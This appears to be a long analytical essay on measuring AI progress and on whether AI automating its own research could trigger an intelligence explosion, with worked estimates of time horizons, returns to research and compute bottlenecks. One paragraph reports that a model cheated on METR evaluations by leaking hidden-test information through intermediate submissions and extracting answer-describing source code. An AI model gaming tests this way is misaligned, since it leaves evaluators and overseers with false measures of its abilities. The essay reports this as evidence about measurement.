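METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent will complete with a given reliability. Human time gives METR a common scale for very different tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no single one is easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models. One has 66 small steps in software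 work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR first has people do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

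odds of success = (h ÷ t)ᵇ,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is one hour and b is 1. A 15-minute task then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, and a four-hour task has odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The same model has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. Neither figure is the time that the model itself spends working.

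*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main results. GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR later estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using.

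To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but the strongest models solve some of the hardest tasks. For Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

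Cheating causes even more uncertainty, because finding an exploit takes a different skill from the one the task was supposed to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts.

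Critics also doubt the scale. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that METR took over its tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. A person can count the r's in "strawberry" in seconds, yet language models used to get the answer wrong. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes, while a computer does it instantly. So the horizon is an average over the tasks METR chose, and a different selection could give a different number.

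In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased group of people. He adds that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR acknowledges. A program can score them, they involve no other agents, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. These are strong objections to reading a 12-hour horizon as the ability to replace a person for 12 hours, but weaker objections to the trend. If METR's people were all three times slower than real experts, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task, which is possible, since a lack of specialist knowledge may slow people down more on long tasks.

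Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The new tasks partly solve the problem with the longest horizons, but open-ended work is also the hardest to score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human timings by combining scores from many benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index gives each model an ability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A computer then chooses the values that best fit the formula

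expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Because Epoch has scores for many models on several benchmarks, it can place an old, easy test and a new, hard one on the same scale even if no model gets a useful score on both.

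GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, o1 about 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, 167. As with degrees Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't make GPT-6 Astra "33% more capable" than GPT-4. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated that the rate since September 2024 had been 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one clear acceleration, followed by nearly linear growth.

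Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration. The futurist Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading models.

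### Linear or exponential?

The same AI progress looks exponential when measured by the horizon, which doubles every few months, and linear when measured by Epoch's index, which rises by about the same number of points each year. Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months.

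This affects one of Thorstad's main objections. Thorstad uses the linear gains that Thompson and colleagues found in chess, Go and forecasting to argue that intelligence grows sublinearly, or less than in proportion to computing power. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would require it to grow faster still.

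Chess is a good test because the Elo formula, applied earlier to AlphaGo Zero, converts a lead in points into odds of winning. Suppose that computing power grows tenfold every five years and that each tenfold increase adds 200 points, a round number chosen for the example.

| Years | Computing power | Elo gain | Odds against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 times | 200 | 3.2 to 1 |
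| 10 | 100 times | 400 | 10 to 1 |
| 15 | 1,000 times | 600 | 32 to 1 |
| 20 | 10,000 times | 800 | 100 to 1 |

The Elo column rises linearly, while the odds column rises exponentially. Thorstad is right that the odds grow more slowly than computing power, rising 100-fold while it rises 10,000-fold, but they still grow exponentially over time. Sublinear returns to computing power are therefore compatible with exponential progress, if progress is measured by something like the odds.

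Percentages are also misleading because the size of an improvement depends on whether we count successes or errors. When accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, it improves by only a tenth, but nine-tenths of the errors disappear. No score with a maximum of 100% can grow exponentially for long, however fast the underlying ability improves. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, credit Toby Walsh with the general point that growth can look exponential on one measure of intelligence and linear on another.

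Thorstad expected his opponents to reply that these measures correlate only imperfectly with intelligence. He invited them to supply better ones that show consistent exponential increases, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. The best candidate so far is the time horizon, which METR published a year after his paper appeared and which can also be compared with its inputs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 196 days for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the horizon multiplies by about 3.6 and 17 a year, respectively.

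MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, the horizon has grown roughly as compute to the power 0.86 on the long trend, slightly less than proportionally, and to the power of about 1.9 on the recent trend, much more than proportionally. If the input also includes better algorithms, so that it grows 13-fold a year, the powers are 0.5 and 1.1. Thorstad's claim of sublinear growth therefore holds over the full series but not for the models since 2024.

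He also required a measure of intelligence to track the ability to design better AI, which the time horizon does not yet do. Hours are a more natural unit than index points, but doubling the time horizon from one minute to two may do almost nothing for AI research, while doubling it from one month to two could change that research completely. Only a measure of the research itself could show whether the acceleration is the kind the singularity hypothesis predicts.

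### Extending the trend

Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in forecasts when the curves are extended. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and counts 40 hours as a working week. The middle row uses the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart.

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after two years | Horizon after two years |
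|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 17 times | about 290 times | about 88 working weeks |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | about 19 working weeks |
| 196 days | about 3.6 times | about 13 times | about 4 working weeks |

After two years on the fastest trend, an AI would complete half of the projects that take a person well over a year. On the slowest trend, it would complete half of those that take a month. Every row starts from the same horizon, so the table leaves out the uncertainty in that number. If the true horizon was 5 hours or 66 hours, every result would change in proportion.

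The 89-day doubling time seems the least reliable guide, because it comes from a short period and METR's March 2026 correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A four-month doubling time also fits the recent pace of Epoch's index. But even a constant 89-day doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. An intelligence explosion in the strong sense requires doubling times that keep shrinking, and one change of slope is weak evidence of that.

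Reinforcement learning may explain the faster growth. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, it predicts that the gains from reinforcement learning will slow as its share of compute grows, and it dates the slowdown to 2026 or 2027. If so, the faster growth is temporary. The evidence so far does not rule this out, though there was no clear sign of a slowdown by late 2026.

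*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning first. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, a large part of METR's faster trend probably comes from models reasoning at length and using tools, and much less from what a network can do in a single step.

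### From test suites to real research

Naam thinks the benchmark trends are badly misleading about AI research. He estimates from internal company records that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths he derives from Epoch's index are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap comes from METR's human timings, which are based on generally skilled programmers. An expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast.

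A constant 33-fold gap would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI has hardly changed. In Naam's earlier account of the company's data, that horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and much the same in July alone.

OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks complicate this picture. From March to October 2026, success without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fit METR's formula to both rates. The results are:

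| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2 hours 10 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely grew. These are rough estimates from two points per curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, although they agree well with Naam's. The estimates suggest that models got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Naam's evidence of slow progress therefore depends partly on the success rate he chose.

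Which success rate matters depends on how easily the work can be checked. If a project needs ten successive steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the project succeeds only about 11% of the time. But if a program can identify a correct result, four independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, will produce at least one correct result 94% of the time. The 50% horizon is therefore the better guide for research that a program can easily check, such as making a piece of code run faster. For choosing a research direction, which is harder to check, even the 80% horizon may overstate what AI can do.

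The time-horizon scale also cannot measure machines far beyond human level, because nobody can record how long people take to do a task that people cannot do. And a system that could finish any project a person could, however long, would have an infinite horizon even if it was no better than a person. So a curve that rises to infinity on METR's chart would not have to be an intelligence explosion.

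### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

Sceptics often expect progress to follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, which grows fastest at its midpoint. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with an S-curve that starts in the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

y = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ).

| Year | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
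| S-curve | 31 | 114 | 506 | 804 | 970 |

After five doublings, the exponential and the S-curve differ by 3%. In year ten, near the midpoint of the S-curve, they differ by a factor of two, which is still much smaller than the factor of 13 spanned by METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate from the early data. With a ceiling of a million, the S-curve would follow the exponential almost exactly throughout the first decade.

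So a good exponential fit is no evidence against a ceiling, but only a low ceiling would be evidence against a singularity. An S-curve that rises from 1 to a million doubles nearly twenty times, and a thousandfold increase takes only ten doublings.

World population shows how long a wrong curve can keep fitting. Von Foerster's 1960 hyperbola, with its infinity on 13 November 2026, was approximately

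population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99.

For 1975, fifteen years after publication, the formula gives 3.6 billion people, and the actual number was about 4 billion. The population stayed above the formula's figure until the mid-1990s. For 2020 the formula gives almost 27 billion, more than three times the actual number.

The slowdown was visible in the growth rate some 25 years before the population itself dropped below the hyperbola. On a hyperbola, the relative growth rate has to keep rising, and this one required about 1.5% a year in 1960 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then slowed. For AI, this is a reason to watch the doubling time more closely than the latest record, although noisy measurements make doubling times hard to estimate too.

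Forecasts based on S-curves can go wrong in the same way, since they also require guessing the part of the curve that has not happened yet. Everitt and colleagues mention that in 2002 Modis fitted a logistic curve to the growth of complexity in the universe and concluded that this growth should have peaked around 1990.

### A forecast from counts of AI systems

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) model the history of AI as three overlapping logistic curves (S-curves), one for each wave of enthusiasm. In their fit, the third wave, deep learning, grows fastest in mid-2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental theoretical breakthrough. They conclude that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

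The study's weakness is that its two datasets don't measure what AI can do. The main one is the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and the second is the cumulative number of AI papers on the arXiv preprint site from 2008 to 2023. GPT-4 adds one to the count of systems, just as a far weaker system does. That count could level off because a few companies are building much larger models, even while those models improve faster than ever. The count of arXiv papers measures how many people work on AI and where they post their results.

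The ceiling in Jin and colleagues' fit is also an extrapolation, because their data end in 2023, about half a year before the fitted midpoint. Their separate fits for universities, companies and collaborations between them level off at a combined total of about 1,255 systems, but their fit for all systems levels off at about 1,740. Some systems may belong to none of the three groups, but the gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the ceiling.

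Jin and colleagues compared their model with several others. It clearly beat a simple exponential, but a log-periodic power law did almost as well on the total. This formula, best known from the study of financial bubbles, describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date. On the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, the three logistic curves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88. Lower is better, but a difference of 0.33 is negligible. The logistic model's average percentage error was much smaller, 3.4% against 15.4%, which is some reason to prefer it. The data still cannot exclude a curve that heads for a singularity instead of a plateau.

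Later progress is not a clear test of the forecast either. If AI ability followed the third logistic curve, with its midpoint in 2024, the pace of progress in late 2026 would be only about 7% below its peak, a drop far too small for METR's or Epoch's measurements to detect. The pace would not fall by half until about 2032.

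## If AI reached human level, would an explosion follow?

Suppose an AI company builds a system that can do everything its researchers do, equally well. The company could run as many AI researchers as its computers allowed, and every gain in software efficiency would let the same computers run more of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion might not follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. The difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the workforce's capacity to find them. The work could also stall for lack of something that extra researchers cannot supply, such as computers for experiments.

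Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would undergo "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of people and the amount of compute stayed fixed. In the simple growth model, this happens when the returns parameter r is above 1.

### How fast does research get harder?

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is the eighteenfold rise in the research needed to keep Moore's law going. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* attributes this figure to the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They calculated how many researchers the semiconductor industry's research spending could have hired by dividing it by researchers' wages. According to New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*, chip density meanwhile grew by a steady 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth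 rate divided by the number of researchers, so by 2014 it had fallen by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

They found much the same for corn and soybeans. Yields rose steadily for half a century, but spending on breeding and engineering better crops increased more than twentyfold. Including research on such things as pesticides and fertilisers, the increase was about sixfold. Cotton and wheat were exceptions for long periods, when yields kept growing at the same rate with roughly constant research.

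In AI, research input would grow along with the AI itself, so the question is whether r exceeds 1. When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, one can estimate r by counting how often each doubled. At 35% a year, chip density doubled about 18.6 times in 43 years. An eighteenfold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings, so r was roughly

18.6 ÷ 4.2 = 4.4.

For corn, yields only about doubled while the narrow measure of research doubled more than four times, which makes r about 0.2.

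Chips and corn both had sharply diminishing returns to research, but chips were far above the threshold for an explosion and corn was far below it. Chip progress did not explode because a chip with twice as many transistors did not do the work of twice as many chip designers. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity is therefore poor evidence against an explosion in AI, where the product might do the research.

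### Estimates of r for software

In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software. One was software for linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that contains enough of every nutrient. Their "naive" estimates compare the growth rate of efficiency with that of research input, much like the calculation for chips. A more complex method fits an equation in which luck also affects progress.

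Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used these estimates in *Rebooting the Singularity* to argue that the growth assumptions of the strong singularity hypothesis are plausible for machine learning. The draft gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, but a reader who checked it found a central estimate of 1.077. The reader also found that the lower end of a 90% interval, given as 0.082 to 2.42, should have been 0.82. Kirk-Giannini accepted the correction to the interval. He explained that he had meant to use the naive estimates but had mistakenly included one figure from the complex model, 1.58, instead of the naive value of 1.66.

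The errors are small, but the difference between the methods matters. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take about eight years at r = 1.077 and a little over four at r = 1.51. The corrected interval, from 0.82 to 2.42, is wider still. At the low end, progress keeps slowing and ten doublings take about 22 years, while at the high end they take three.

Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a similar rough estimate for AI research. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Salaries account for around a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and gets a weight of one third, total research input grows about threefold a year. The table shows the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research input, both measured in doublings.

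| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 |

All four rates are published estimates, but the lower two cover only pretraining, while the higher two cover the whole process of building a model. Outsiders do not know how much compute went into most models since 2024, so they cannot say which rate is closest. The comparison also assumes that the growth rates were steady, and it leaves out the compute companies use to run models for research, for which no figures exist. The table suggests that r is probably near 1 or above it, but nobody can yet rule out a value below 1.

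The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) are more pessimistic. They found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, since r can be above 1 even when every doubling takes more research than the last.

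The effects of people and compute are hard to separate in past data because companies added both at once. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* accepts the simple model as a starting point but warns of problems in applying it. An AI company could learn more by giving similar research teams very different amounts of compute and comparing what they achieve.

### Does a copy count as another researcher?

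An AI company would increase its research workforce by running more copies of one model, and copies may add less than different people do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, points out that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes a larger effect. In their model, doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

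A critic of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's draft objected that every human researcher brings different ideas and training, whereas AI copies are identical. The critic added that in OpenAI's results, accuracy rises only linearly as compute grows exponentially. Kirk-Giannini replied that the accuracy results concern a single task, while copies of a researcher would work on many tasks in parallel. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. Hiring also has diminishing returns, because a company that keeps recruiting from a fixed pool ends up with researchers much weaker than Ava.

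The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava might be as good as a few more researchers, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that ten different people each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

Now suppose a single Ava also solves 20% of problems, but 60% of problems fall into her blind spots, where no copy can succeed. Each copy has an even chance of solving each of the remaining problems. Ten copies solve about 40% of all problems, and so do a million copies. The average ability of one researcher is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict how well a large group would do.

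Naam thinks the available experiments look more like the second case. He accepts that many agents can solve many separate problems quickly, but finds that they help much less with harder ones. In the clearest evidence from large teams, the gains grow with the logarithm of the number of agents or more slowly.

Logarithmic returns would be too weak for an explosion. If the pace of research is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers L, then 1% more researchers speed it up by only 1 ÷ ln L percent, or about 0.14% with a thousand researchers and 0.07% with a million. This percentage corresponds to λ in the growth model, where r = λ/β. As long as ideas get harder to find at a fixed rate β, r must fall below 1 as L grows.

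The number of agents working on a problem doesn't show how much they speed up the work, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result illustrates. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of agent time in total. One agent might have needed a century to get the same result if the work divided perfectly, but only 88 hours if a single agent happened to find the right approach and the others contributed nothing. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, predicts more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents.

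The answer depends largely on how AI research makes progress. If most progress comes from thousands of separate improvements to code, data and training methods, copies of a human-level AI should help a great deal, at least until they run out of improvements they can find. If progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, a million copies with the same blind spot may be hardly better than a hundred. Developers could train several different models to reduce shared blind spots, but each would need its own compute.

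### When one step cannot be hurried

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them planning, programming and analysing results, and a training run takes the other 10. If AI makes the human work 10 times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and if it makes that work 100 times as fast, the project takes just under 11. Even if that work becomes instantaneous, the training run still takes 10 days, so the project can never be more than 10 times as fast.

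The same arithmetic applies to software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. AI progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

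Researchers can sometimes remove the limit, because once they have finished everything else they can work on the slow step. They might shorten the training run or learn the same thing from a smaller one. A tenfold speed-up would be an enormous change even if no further speed-up followed, and it might satisfy the weak version of the singularity hypothesis. The strong version requires a way around each new bottleneck.

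### Compute for experiments

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. The feedback loop in software is supposed to work with a fixed stock of computers, so whether an explosion follows depends heavily on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

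Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The table shows the effect of adding researchers while compute stays fixed, in a standard model that gives both inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity | Research output with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
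| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | just under 2 times |

When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and more researchers can always make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements and research output has a ceiling.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity from data on leading AI companies. Researchers and compute are substitutes in their baseline model, which counts all research compute, but complements in their other model, which adjusts for the growing size of the best networks. They make this adjustment because an idea that works in a small network may fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive.

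Better software might also ease the bottleneck directly. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. But this helps only if experiments of the old size are still useful. If every important experiment needs a network as large as the best current one, the extra efficiency goes into larger networks and the number of experiments stays the same.

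The threshold for r depends heavily on this. Suppose that the elasticity is 1, that researchers count for a third of research input, and that the number of useful experiments is fixed. Doubling the number of AI researchers then increases research input by only 2^(1/3), or 26%, and an explosion requires r above 3. If efficiency gains also double the number of useful experiments, the threshold falls back to 1. Rough estimates of r for AI research reach 2.1 when they count compute, which would be high enough for an explosion only in the second case.

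A large AI workforce might also need fewer experiments, because it could plan each one more carefully and run only the most promising. Sceptics answer that even carefully developed ideas eventually need compute-intensive tests. Both claims are reasonable, and data from a period when compute grew every year are weak evidence of how research would go if compute suddenly stopped growing.

### Chips and energy

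The bottleneck would matter less if AI earned enough to pay for more computers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional. Such a chip might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would then invest trillions of dollars in chip production, assign huge numbers of AI workers to it, and use the new chips to earn still more.

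This feedback loop is plausible, but the example assumes that AI work keeps its price as the supply of workers multiplies. If the added workers drove the price of AI labour below $2 an hour, the profit would disappear. New chip factories also take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave such economic loops out of their calibration because they expect them to be slower than the loop in software. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that economic growth would increase dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation, but might not cause it alone.

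Energy limits the growth of hardware much more than the growth of software. Ten doublings of software efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, need no additional electricity. But if AI research used one gigawatt today, a thousandfold increase in the number of chips would take about a thousand gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States, unless the chips became more efficient. An explosion that depended on more hardware would therefore be limited by how quickly power stations could be built, as well as factories.

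### Training data

Better models may also need data that nobody has yet collected. Davidson, in an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, expects AI researchers to solve this problem quickly by finding a more efficient way to learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed far more driving data, so a better method must exist. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently the teenager learns, because those 20 hours follow many years of learning how objects and people move.

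AI can already produce some of its own training data. In mathematics, a model can write many problems and keep the answers that a program confirms. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which worked because the rules determine who has won. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, doubts that AI can learn to run a research company this way. Much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step, collecting enough material would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to the process.

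Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, sees a similar shortage of experts. To train a model to resist attacks through hidden instructions, he needs people who are very good at such attacks, and there are few of them.

Human-level AI would remove part of this problem by definition. If it can do AI research as well as people, it must already have most of the skills that Reed lists, and copies of it could replace McIntyre's scarce experts. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will reach human level soon, or get far beyond it. A model that surpasses every human expert has no better expert to imitate, and in fields where no program can check the answers, it would have to wait for results from the real world.

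### How strong is the loop now?

Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks that making the research fully autonomous would not be enough, because improving AI has diminishing returns at every stage. One of his figures shows how an estimate of that size can arise. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the number of experiments grows as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is

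ln 1.6 ÷ ln 124 ≈ 0.10.

If experiments are a fair measure of research, and each doubling of software efficiency lets the company use twice as many tokens, then the strength of the loop is r × 0.10. It has to exceed 1 for an explosion to follow, so the loop would have to be ten times as strong if r = 1 and five times as strong if r = 2. This reconstruction uses a single figure and is much simpler than a full model, but it gives the same range as Naam's estimate.

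The calculation's obvious weakness is that tokens are a poor measure of the number of AI researchers, since a model that thinks for longer before fixing the same bug uses more tokens without doing more jobs. People at OpenAI also still choose the research priorities, and the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Naam's figure cannot show whether human attention or compute is the bottleneck. If it is human attention, the exponent could rise sharply once AI takes over the last human steps, but if it is compute, the exponent could stay low even after full automation.

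Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three parts:

strength = returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability.

The first part is r, where research input includes people, AI researchers and compute for experiments. For the other two parts, they measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

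Suppose that r is 1 and that each doubling of software efficiency adds five points to the index. To reach the threshold, those five points must double research productivity. If each point raises productivity by 15%, they do, since 1.15⁵ is about 2. If each point raises it by 9%, five points raise it by only 54%, and the strength of the loop is about 0.6.

A loop below 1 still adds to progress. With a strength of 0.6, any improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, which leads to 0.36 more, and so on. The total is

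1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

If people and computers keep increasing at the same rate, a loop with a strength of 0.6 would eventually make AI progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. Neither estimate supports an explosion now, but at a strength of 0.6, the loop would sustain itself if AI's help to research grew by about two thirds. On Naam's estimate, that help would need to grow at least fivefold.

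The 9% figure may be too high. An engineer who writes code twice as fast does not necessarily do research twice as fast, and the reports may exaggerate even the gain in coding. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that AI and human researchers affect algorithmic progress in the same way, so they can use data on past human research to predict the effect of AI. On the other hand, they leave out the economic loops, and they see ample evidence that AI's contribution has been growing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

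Even a feedback loop above 1 might leave most human work unaffected. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the economy. Suppose the combined feedback in AI research is 1.2, but the effect of each efficiency gain on broad capabilities falls by 0.3% whenever efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithmic progress would accelerate, but the total for broad capabilities would be 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth would slow.

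In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson also doubts that rapid gains confined mostly to mathematics and coding would soon transform society. He argues that a country that trained most of its people in mathematics would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world needs too little of it. Such narrow gains would satisfy the strong singularity hypothesis only if they eventually led to AI with much broader abilities.

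### Would another kind of AI face the same limits?

The most general objection is that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in designing better machines. A post by CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares machine design to chess, where added computing power has diminishing returns. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it has grown roughly in proportion to T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. The author, a computer scientist, finds such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design but doesn't claim to know. The argument doesn't depend on neural networks, so it would apply equally to a symbolic program that designed better symbolic programs.

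The limits on chips and energy would apply to anything that runs on computers. Any program would also be easy to copy, and people would still dispute whether copies are good substitutes for different people. That question would be most literal for brain emulations, since a company could emulate Ava herself and run a thousand copies.

Other bottlenecks mainly affect systems that learn. A symbolic program might not need enormous amounts of training data or months of training, and its designers could perhaps test a new version in minutes. An emulated brain would start with the skills of the person it was copied from, though running it might take a great deal of compute.

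The estimates of r apply only partly to AI with a different design. Those for linear programming come from software that contains no neural networks, so they are some evidence about software research in general. Those for AI companies describe the returns to improving today's networks. A different design would start with easy discoveries still to be made, so its r might at first be much higher. Researchers could measure it only after working on the design for some time.

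## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

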